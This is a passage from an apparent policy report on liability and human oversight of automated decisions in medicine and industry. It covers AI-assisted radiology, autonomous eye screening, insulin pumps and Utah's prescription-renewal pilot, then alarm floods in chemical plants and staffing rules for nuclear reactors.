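In a randomised experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist sued by a patient for missing an abnormality. Of the American adults who took part, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and only the information about AI changed. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient, judging that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

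| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When AI found the abnormality that the radiologist had missed, the share siding with the patient was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. When AI had missed it too, the share was lower than with no AI, but only by about six points for the brain bleed and two for the cancer. Information about the software's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, the improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

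The participants read a short description and answered alone, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The comparison between versions is more reliable, and it suggests that radiologists have a legal reason to agree with a positive AI result even when they doubt it. This could lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies, though Sánchez notes that nobody has tested whether it does. A defence lawyer should present evidence of how often the software raises false alarms.

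The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an output, and not to rely only on the fact that the software produced it. This is sensible for difficult cases, but a radiologist who had to write a paragraph about every false mark would lose much of the time that AI saves.

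### How hospitals and vendors divide the cost

Like other employers, a hospital is liable for its staff's negligence, but it can also be negligent itself, for example if it buys unsuitable software or ignores reports of errors. Its contract with the vendor determines how much of the cost it can pass on. Vendors commonly disclaim responsibility for clinical decisions, cap what they will pay and require a clinician to check the output. A hospital can ask for an indemnity, the vendor's promise to cover specified losses.

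Suppose a hospital has to pay a patient $2 million after a radiologist followed a faulty AI output. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital and its insurer bear at least $1.8 million, even if the software was mostly to blame. The vendor might pay the whole amount under an uncapped indemnity for software errors, but it could refuse if the indemnity required proper review and the radiologist had barely looked at the image.

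The contract does not bind the patient, who can still sue the radiologist, the hospital or the vendor. It also may not protect the radiologist. Many American radiologists work for practices separate from the hospital, and an indemnity that covers only the hospital leaves them relying on their own insurance.

In a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals to use their bargaining power to obtain indemnities from vendors and require them to carry insurance. Large hospital groups can do this more easily than small clinics. It would be better if each side paid for the failures it controls, with the vendor liable for undisclosed faults and bad updates and the hospital for poor training and rushed reading. Hospitals also need access to the software's records to prove which of these went wrong.

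### Rules that require a clinician to review the output

Some rules already prevent hospitals and insurers from leaving decisions to software. US federal regulations require a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. Under a Texas law in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must tell patients and must review the records it creates to standards set by the state medical board. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician, rather than software alone, to make any insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

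Professional bodies take a similar view. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing boards, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible when they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed its recommendation. The British Society of Echocardiography wants healthcare professionals to keep the final interpretation of heart ultrasound scans, and warns of automation bias and deskilling (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*). Such guidance is not law, but an expert witness can cite it as evidence of the standard of care.

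These rules make clear who is responsible, but a doctor can comply with many of them by signing a report after a glance. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathology experts, participants relied more on AI advice when they had less time. A hospital that uses AI to justify shorter reading times may therefore weaken the review the law requires, and the doctor who signs the report will be the easiest person to blame.

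Sánchez proposes two ways to check whether review is working. The first is to track how often doctors override the software. This is easy, but a rate near zero could mean either that the doctors are not thinking or that the software is very good. The second, inserting known errors into a sample of test cases, would be more informative.

Hospitals can also regularly audit the work doctors do without AI, which would have shown the Polish centres whether detection kept falling. To have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each audit period. A department could do that many in a few months, but a doctor who did ten a week would need more than a year and a half for each period.

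## Medical systems that act without a clinician's decision

In the radiology and colonoscopy studies, a doctor always made the final decision. Some medical systems now act without a doctor's decision. Screening software decides whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist, and automated pumps adjust insulin doses day and night. Utah is testing an AI system that may eventually renew prescriptions before a doctor reviews them. Removing the clinician removes the risk that they will defer to a wrong recommendation, but someone else then has to notice the system's errors and answer for the harm.

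### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Diabetic retinopathy, as this is called, is easiest to treat early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic screen for it. A staff member photographs each eye twice. The software rejects poor photographs, then reports, without a doctor reading the images, whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and so needs a specialist.

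Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested the system on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's results. For 819 people, both the software's results and the experts' grades were usable.

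| Experts' grading | Software said to refer | Software cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The software's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it identified, was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%). Its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%, slightly higher than the table implies because the researchers corrected for having deliberately recruited some higher-risk patients. Most of the missed cases were less urgent. The software identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease.

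The missing results matter a little. Forty people had no complete expert grading, and sensitivity would have been 80.7% if the experts had contradicted the software on all of them. Another 33 never had photographs good enough for the software to use, and ten of them had the disease, so a clinic has to refer patients whose photographs aren't good enough. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final.

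In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Competitors have followed, including AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients.

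IDx-DR's developer also accepts liability by contract for the system's performance, so the clinician is not liable for it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement "innovative but exceptional". It reverses the usual vendor contract, which leaves clinical decisions to the hospital. It is fair because a family doctor who cannot read a retinal photograph has no way to check the result. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry liability insurance.

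The promise does not cover the clinic's own mistakes, such as screening someone who already has a diagnosis or losing a referral letter. It also does not prevent the patient from suing the doctor, who would then seek payment from the developer.

### How automated insulin delivery works

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, and either too much or too little can put them in hospital. An automated insulin system repeats a loop, typically every five minutes:

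1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose.
2. Software predicts where glucose is heading, allowing for insulin that is still working from earlier doses.
3. The software calculates a dose and keeps it within set limits.
4. The pump delivers the dose, or pauses if the software predicts that glucose will fall too low.
5. If readings stop or a part fails, the system alerts the patient and falls back to a simpler way of dosing, or stops.

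A simplified version of the dose calculation is:

dose = (glucose reading − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin − insulin still active

Suppose an insulin pump's glucose sensor reads 180 mg/dL, the target is 110, each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and half a unit is still active. The dose is (180 − 110) / 40 − 0.5 = 1.25 units. But if the sensor is reading 60 too high, the patient's real level is 120, and the 1.75 units now active will bring it down to 50, dangerously low. The pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered. Real systems usually give corrections in smaller steps and measure again, so a brief sensor error does less damage than one that lasts.

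A clinician prescribes the system and helps choose its settings, but the patient supervises it. With most systems, the patient must still announce meals. The patient also replaces sensors and tubing, answers alarms, does a finger-prick test when a reading seems wrong, and keeps other insulin ready in case the pump fails. The patient is responsible for supervision around the clock, including the time spent asleep, which is about a third of the total.

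The FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns that users who move from an active to a passive role may trust the device too much, lose track of what it is doing and forget how to manage without it. It asks manufacturers to consider these risks and to plan for who will use the device, what training they will have and how closely clinicians will supervise them. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignored it would probably face difficult questions from the FDA when applying to sell a device.

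### What the insulin recalls show about the patient's job

Recent recalls show that automated treatment can still depend heavily on the patient. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Stopping is sensible when a blockage is real, but it is a poor default because a user who sleeps through the alarm goes without insulin. By 28 October 2026 the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America (2026).

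Some disposable Omnipod 5 pumps had a small tear in the internal tubing, so insulin leaked inside the device, sometimes without setting off an alarm. The manufacturer had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by 17 April 2026. In *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026), the FDA told affected users not to rely only on alarms. That is good advice for a known fault, but patients who bought the device to reduce monitoring then have to watch for leaks that may not trigger an alarm.

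Other faults were in the software. According to an FDA (2026) record, the iLet pump could lose contact with its sensor and stop correcting high or low glucose unless the user entered a blood glucose reading or replaced the sensor. The FDA attributed the problem to poor control of software changes. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* concerns a defect in Tandem's Control-IQ+ software that could give an unexpected extra dose. PlainRecalls (2026) reports that a timing error between processors in Medtronic's MiniMed 780G could suspend insulin delivery.

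Alerts can also fail to reach the patient. In February 2025 the FDA warned that some people had not received or heard smartphone alerts they thought they had switched on. AONL (2025), an association of nursing leaders, reported that some of these cases may have contributed to serious harm, including death.

These counts cannot be converted into injury rates because the notices do not include how many people used the devices or for how long. The counts also leave out the harm that automation prevents. In a six-month trial that Sue Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 168 people with type 1 diabetes received either an automated system or a sensor and pump without automatic control. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and stayed at 59% without it. Returning to manual dosing would therefore be a bad remedy for most users. Better fallback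 modes and alarms that also reach a second person would help more.

A patient injured by a faulty pump can bring a product liability claim, but the manufacturer may argue that the patient ignored an alarm, and comparative fault could then reduce the damages. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding approval process. A patient who uses such a device may be responsible for most of its supervision yet have little chance of compensation if it injures them.

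### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a health technology company. Patients ask its AI system to renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already given them. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a list of 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

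The system checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons not to renew, such as a conflicting condition, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from AI and send any of them to a Doctronic doctor. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. In Baum and Laux's terms, the doctor is a gate in the first phase and closer to an auditor in the second.

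The pilot was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew, so in about six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed the prescription and the doctor would not. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The state has started an independent review.

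Some disagreements may have been trivial. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A doctor also had to authorise each renewal, so the results reflect the combined performance of the doctor and the AI.

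The same update mentions an outside test that found possible weaknesses when people deliberately tried to trick the system. The office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and plans to measure them in later phases.

Utah's medical licensing board asked for the state's AI prescription-renewal pilot to stop. The AI office replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That reply addresses the concern only for the first phase. In May, the office also examined in a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Access would help catch changes since the first prescription that patients do not mention, a common danger in renewals.

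Doctronic said at launch that its malpractice insurance covered the AI system. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient gets paid, up to the policy's limits, but someone still has to establish what went wrong. In the first phase, the reviewing doctor may also be liable for approving a bad renewal, as a radiologist may be for accepting a bad reading.

The three systems divide control and responsibility as follows.

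| | Eye screening | Automated insulin | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine decides | Whether to refer the patient | How much insulin to give, within limits | Whether to renew an existing prescription |
| Who can stop it | The clinic can refer the patient anyway | The patient or a carer | The reviewing doctor in the first phase, and the pharmacist |
| Who learns the result | The clinic and patient, during the visit | The patient, through the pump or phone | The patient and pharmacist |
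| Who answers for harm | The developer for the software, and the clinic for using it properly | The manufacturer for defects, though a patient's own fault may reduce the damages | Doctronic and its insurer, and possibly the reviewing doctor |

### When the FDA regulates medical software

American law exempts some software from device regulation if a clinician can check its reasoning. The FDA explains how it applies this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

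- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

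Small changes to a product can determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. Software that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can be exempt, but software that analyses the image is a device. A single laboratory blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is regulated.

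The last example depends on how much time the clinician has. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act urgently cannot properly consider other information and is more prone to automation bias. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not defined when a decision becomes time-critical, so a developer whose software gives a doctor two hours to respond has to guess whether that decision qualifies.

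Eye-screening software is a device because it analyses images. Automated insulin systems fail several of the conditions, and the FDA treats even a simple insulin-dose calculator for patients as a device. Doctronic's status is less clear. In the first phase its recommendations go to a doctor, which looks more like decision support. Once it renews prescriptions by itself, it replaces the doctor's judgement and, by the guidance's logic, should count as a device. But Utah waived its own rules for the pilot, and the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

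The fourth condition is the weakest part of this approach. It depends on whether a clinician could review the software's reasoning, and the FDA recommends that developers disclose the inputs, the method, the test results and any missing data. But clinicians may not read this information, and the mammography experiments suggest that many will defer to the software even when nothing is urgent. The FDA suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review a recommendation. It should expect such tests more often, and the test cases should include deliberately wrong recommendations.

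### Should a nominal reviewer stay?

When a doctor signs off on a system's output after only a glance, the developer can blame the doctor for an error, while the doctor blames the software. If no one reviews the output, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible. This helps patients only if the developer accepts that responsibility, as IDx-DR's developer has agreed to do, and can pay compensation.

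Access to care is the better argument for autonomous screening. Take 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 200 have more than mild retinopathy, close to the rate in the trial before recruitment focused on higher-risk patients. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye specialists found 33%, 34% and 73% of such cases. Even at 73%, specialists would find 73 of the 200 if half the patients attended. If software at the family doctor's office screened everyone, it would find about 174, but it would also refer about 74 people unnecessarily. Full attendance is optimistic, but *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which autonomous screening raised completion to 100% among young people with diabetes. Patients still have to see a specialist for treatment.

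Improved access in Utah is less certain. People who run out of tablets because they cannot get an appointment could benefit a great deal. But the service needs internet access, and Drug Topics (2026) notes that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and the pharmacy may then contact their usual doctor instead.

The main argument for keeping a clinician is that people sometimes notice things nobody asked them to look for. In the eye trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software cleared six of them. It also cleared 13 of 26 people with other changes to the retina, some of which can be early signs of another eye disease. The software was built only to find retinopathy, so by that standard these were not errors, but an eye specialist might have followed them up. Software faults can also affect every user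 of the same version at once, while a careless doctor harms only their own patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* adds that removing the clinician ends a continual source of feedback on the system's performance.

How much the lack of a clinician's review matters depends on what happens after a mistake. In eye screening, a false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct it before treatment. Missed disease can usually be caught at the next annual check, though the software may well miss it again in the same patient. Eye screening therefore has the strongest case for doing without a reviewer. No clinician could approve an insulin dose every five minutes, so the realistic choice there is between better and worse support for the patient. Prescription renewal has the weakest case so far, because the reviewing doctors still disagree with the AI fairly often and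 nobody has shown which is right.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards takes less work than reviewing them all, but it is likely to miss rare failures. If one renewal in 500 is seriously wrong, a doctor who checks 50 out of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing even one. Checking all 1,000 raises the chance to about 86%, provided the doctor recognises the error. Utah's plan to review every decision in the second phase is therefore sensible. Speed also matters, because a doctor who spots a bad 90-day renewal within a week can still stop the patient from taking most of the tablets.

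## Chemical plants and reactors: operators counted as a layer of protection

Engineers who design chemical plants estimate the operator's reliability numerically. They might assume that an operator who hears an alarm will fail to prevent the accident one time in ten, and they use that figure in the same calculation as the figures for valves and shutdown equipment. Boeing, in contrast, had assumed that its pilots would always respond correctly. With an explicit figure, anyone can calculate how much a plant's safety depends on its operators, and how much less safe the plant is if they cannot do what the designers expected.

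### The layers and the formula

Consider a reactor in which two chemicals combine and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. If the cooling fails, the mixture gets hotter and reacts faster, which heats it further. A typical plant has four layers of equipment and people to prevent the vessel from bursting:

1. The normal control system measures the temperature and adjusts the cooling.
2. If the temperature keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator opens a backup water supply.
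3. At a higher temperature, a separate automatic system shuts off the supply of chemicals.
4. If pressure still builds up, a relief valve opens and vents the gas.

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often an accident will get past all the layers:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

The initiating frequency is how often something goes wrong in the first place. Each P is one layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer fails when needed.

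Suppose the cooling control fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100. The relief valve will then have to vent toxic gas 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the relief valve also fails one time in 100, the vessel will burst about once in a million years.

A site with 50 hazards like this one would expect a toxic release about once in 200 years. If so many alarms sound at once that the operators cannot respond usefully, their probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 1, and the site can expect a release every 20 years.

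The shutdown system's probability of failure depends on how often someone tests it, because a valve can seize up without anyone noticing. The average probability is roughly the rate of hidden failures multiplied by half the time between tests. With 0.02 hidden failures a year and yearly tests, it is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. If the company tests only every five years, it rises to 0.05, and the release becomes five times as likely.

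### When a plant can count on its operator

The formula is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose half of the cooling failures come from a faulty temperature sensor that the alarm also uses. In those cases no alarm sounds, so the operator's probability of failure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 instead of 0.1. A second alarm for the same operator does not add another layer, because an operator who is confused or out of the room will probably miss both.

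The operator also needs enough time. If the mixture takes 20 minutes to go from the alarm temperature to the shutdown temperature, and the backup water takes five minutes to have an effect, the operator has 15 minutes to notice, understand and act. That is only five more than the ten minutes that Johnsen and Park observed people can need in a crisis. If the mixture took only 12 minutes, the operator would have seven, and the designers should not count on a response.

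The operator needs a clear alarm, a written procedure for responding to it, and regular practice. The company has to test the alarm and the equipment the operator would use.

Even when a plant meets all these conditions, engineers usually assume that the operator's probability of failure is at least 0.1. This is the normal limit in practice under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. A company that wants to claim a lower probability has to design the alarm and the response to the same standard as a safety system. The British alarm guide EEMUA 191 advises against ever claiming a probability below 0.01 for an operator.

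The limit makes sense because human reliability is hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that operators fail less than one time in ten, a company would need 29 successful surprise drills in a row, or 299 to show that they fail less than one time in 100. Few plants could run that many realistic drills for a single alarm, and the operators would soon learn to expect them.

### 275 alarms in 11 minutes at Milford Haven

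On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise the plant while liquid built up and overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The accident injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

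According to the official investigation report, there were 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.3 seconds. Two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on them. If each alarm had needed 15 seconds of one operator's attention, the two of them would have needed 34 minutes, even with the work split evenly.

The initial fault and the operators' failure were not independent, because the disruption that required their response also set off alarms that made responding nearly impossible. This is common in a serious upset, since one failed pump or power supply disturbs everything connected to it. A failure probability of 0.1 may be reasonable for an operator responding to a single alarm in calm conditions, but it can be far too optimistic in the kind of emergency the analysis is meant to cover.

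Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists poor maintenance and a modification whose possible consequences nobody had assessed. It also notes that the control-room screens gave no overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview might have shown the operators that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving.

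The investigators recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish from the rest. They also said that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on someone responding to a control-system alarm. Prosecutors charged the companies that owned the plant, and a court fined them. The operators did not face charges, unlike Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, who had been accused of watching television.

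### Limits on alarms

EEMUA 191, first published in 1999, set numerical benchmarks for a manageable alarm workload. In normal operation, an operator should get no more than about one alarm every ten minutes. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, while more than 100 is excessive. The operators at Milford Haven were getting alarms at a rate of about 257 every ten minutes.

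An average alarm rate does not show whether alarms arrive in floods. One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, and a plant would have the same average if 100 of them arrived in ten minutes and the other 44 were spread over the rest of the day. The international standard IEC 62682 therefore covers floods separately, and a common definition of a flood is more than ten alarms for one operator in ten minutes.

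Most companies reduce the number of alarms by removing those that require no action and suppressing those that follow automatically from another event. For example, a pump that has been shut down on purpose does not need a low-flow alarm. Suppressing alarms has a risk, because someone has to decide in advance which ones will be irrelevant. Engineers should therefore review suppressed alarms whenever the plant changes.

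An inspector or a court can use these standards as evidence of good practice, although they are not laws. Mandatory rules seem to have more lasting effects. According to Johnsen and Park, a 2015 HSE study found that requiring companies by regulation to consider human factors permanently increased their willingness to do so. Norway's petroleum safety regulator, for example, requires the industry to use an international standard for designing control rooms.

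### Pipeline rules on fatigue, workload and training

The United States has made many of these duties law for pipelines, whose controllers may supervise hundreds of miles of pipe from one room. The federal pipeline safety agency issued the rules in 2009. Pipeline companies must:

- define each controller's responsibilities and authority, including in an emergency
- schedule shifts so that controllers have enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep, and set a maximum number of working hours
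- teach controllers and their supervisors to recognise fatigue
- check every month for safety alarms that someone has switched off or that have sounded falsely
- measure each controller's workload at least once a year, to make sure they have time to analyse and respond to alarms
- train controllers to handle abnormal conditions, using a simulator or a tabletop exercise.

The rules place these duties on the company, which controls staffing and equipment and must keep records showing that it complies. But the rules do not set a maximum number of alarms, and the company chooses its own limit on working hours, subject to inspection. This lets a small gas network and a national oil pipeline make different arrangements, but it also makes it harder for an inspector to prove that a controller has too much to do.

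The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, shows why fatigue and workload matter. Johnsen and Park cite it as an accident caused by too many alarms and too much work. The heavy workload is well documented. One control-room operator was responsible for three units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. But an important alarm for high liquid level never sounded. Testing that alarm might have helped, but limiting the number of alarms would not have.

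Controllers can also misinterpret working alarms. In July 2010, before companies had to comply with most of the new rules, an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan. Controllers in Canada thought the alarms came from a gap in the column of oil, which can happen during a shutdown, and restarted the pipeline twice. The leak continued for 17 hours. The NTSB criticised the controllers' training and how the control-room team worked together, and the pipeline agency later required companies to hold team exercises.

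### Fixed crew sizes for reactors

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. The government responded in part by requiring more people in the control room. Before the accident, a reactor needed only one operator at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call, according to *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

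The 1983 rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets minimum crews for each shift. A site with one operating reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, all individually licensed. Two reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and someone with a licence must be at the controls. Plants also had to provide a shift technical advisor, an engineer who could help the crew diagnose an unfamiliar problem.

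A fixed number is easy to check, and a company cannot negotiate it down to save money. However, the NRC based these numbers on large water-cooled reactors, and the table only goes up to three reactors. NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors controlled from one room. Their cooling depends mainly on natural circulation, so operators have much less to do in an emergency.

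The NRC has had a formal process for reviewing exemptions since 2005. In 2021 it accepted a NuScale plan for three licensed operators to run all 12 reactors without a shift technical advisor. It based the decision to drop the advisor on an analysis of the operators' tasks, a test of the proposed crew in a control room, the design of the displays and the training programme. It also considered that a second senior operator could help and that the crew would have ample time to call for outside assistance.

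The savings are large because a plant needs several crews to cover nights, holidays and training. With five crews, one conventional reactor needs at least 20 licensed operators, while NuScale's 12 reactors would need 15. This gives companies a strong incentive to propose small crews, so the quality of the evidence is very important.

### Part 53 and the evidence for a smaller crew

The new Part 53 rules took effect on 29 April 2026. They are optional, so companies can still apply under the older rules (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*). Under Part 53, each company proposes its own staffing plan instead of following a fixed table of operator numbers, and the NRC approves the plan as part of the operating licence.

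As in force in July 2026, the US federal regulation *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR, 2026) requires the company to explain which safety functions it assigns to people, to automation and to the plant's physical characteristics. If the plant needs operators to help control an accident, the company must also use human factors analysis to show that its proposed crew is large and qualified enough in every mode of operation.

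The NRC's guidance tells reviewers to look for several kinds of evidence:

- an analysis of the tasks in the full range of conditions, including those with the highest workload
- job descriptions that do not give one person conflicting responsibilities, such as keeping an overview of the plant while also operating equipment
- realistic travel and response times for anyone who is not already in the control room
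- a test of the proposed crew.

This is much closer to what the 737 MAX needed than a standard assumption about response times, but it depends on choosing difficult enough tests. A crew that knows it is in a licensing test will be alert, and the company has a reason to avoid scenarios it might fail. Reviewers should therefore ask for tests with several faults at once, including a failure of the automation itself, which Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study did not test.

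Industry groups wanted fewer requirements. One commenter argued that much of the section had no equivalent in the older rules and should be deleted. The NRC (2026) replied that a company free to choose its own arrangements has to explain them. For example, some designs combine the operator's job with other work around the site, and a well-designed alarm panel is of little use if the operator is too far away to hear it. But the agency agreed to remove a requirement to state the number of support staff, such as maintenance workers.

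Part 53 also replaces the shift technical advisor with a more flexible requirement that engineering expertise be available. The engineer can be on the crew or off site, and can cover several plants of similar design if the company shows the workload is manageable. The NRC has previously accepted a response time of up to ten minutes. An engineer who covers six plants may be easy to reach on a normal day, but a regional power cut could lead operators at all six to call at once, much as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

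Once the NRC has approved a plan, the company must follow it, according to eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026). The number of people on shift is now set differently, but an inspector can still check it.

### Reactors that do not count on their operators

Part 53 creates a separate class, "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", for plants that can handle accidents without human help. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets out five criteria. The plant must meet its safety limits, and its risk assessment must meet the required standards, without relying on human action. The analysis that assigns tasks must not give people any action needed for safety. The plant's safety features must keep working even if someone makes a plausible mistake, and must not need manual operation when equipment fails. The extra layers of protection against unexpected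 events must not depend on important human actions.

In terms of the layer formula, the designers have to set the operator's probability of failure to 1 and still get an acceptable result. The formula normally covers only operators who help or do nothing, but the criteria also require a plant in the new class to tolerate operators who make an accident worse, as those at Three Mile Island did by shutting off the emergency cooling.

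These plants still need operators, who work under a general licence rather than individual ones. The company must have enough of them to monitor fuelled reactors continuously, and they must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. They are likely to be bored, and after months without a fault they may be slow to notice one. Missing a fault would be a serious problem in a car that depends on its driver, but these plants should remain safe if it happens. Operators are mainly useful for dealing with something the designers did not foresee.

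Automation also gets more authority in routine operation. Under Part 53, a reactor can adjust its output automatically to match grid demand, provided that an operator, an automated control system or a protection system with extra-cautious limits can immediately block an unsafe demand. In an emergency, a licensed person still has to approve any departure from the plant's licence conditions.

The older rules may change too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures to modernise them, according to Power Magazine, following a presidential order for a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. If the agency ever replaces the fixed crew table for existing reactors, it should demand the same evidence from their owners, because most of those plants do count on their operators in an accident and the owners would save money by employing fewer of them.

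### Machine learning in plant control

Machine learning has begun to take over the normal control layer in chemical plants. In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a system trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) run a distillation column for 35 days. The plant kept its conventional safety systems.

Functional-safety standards, which cover equipment that a plant relies on for safety, make it much harder to use machine learning in the shutdown layer. Engineers normally write down exactly what safety software must do, then check the program against that specification. A trained neural network has no step-by-step logic to check. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, recommended against using AI for fault correction above the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, is more permissive.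 It distinguishes between AI that engineers can assess with existing methods, AI that needs additional evidence, and AI for which no adequate method yet exists.

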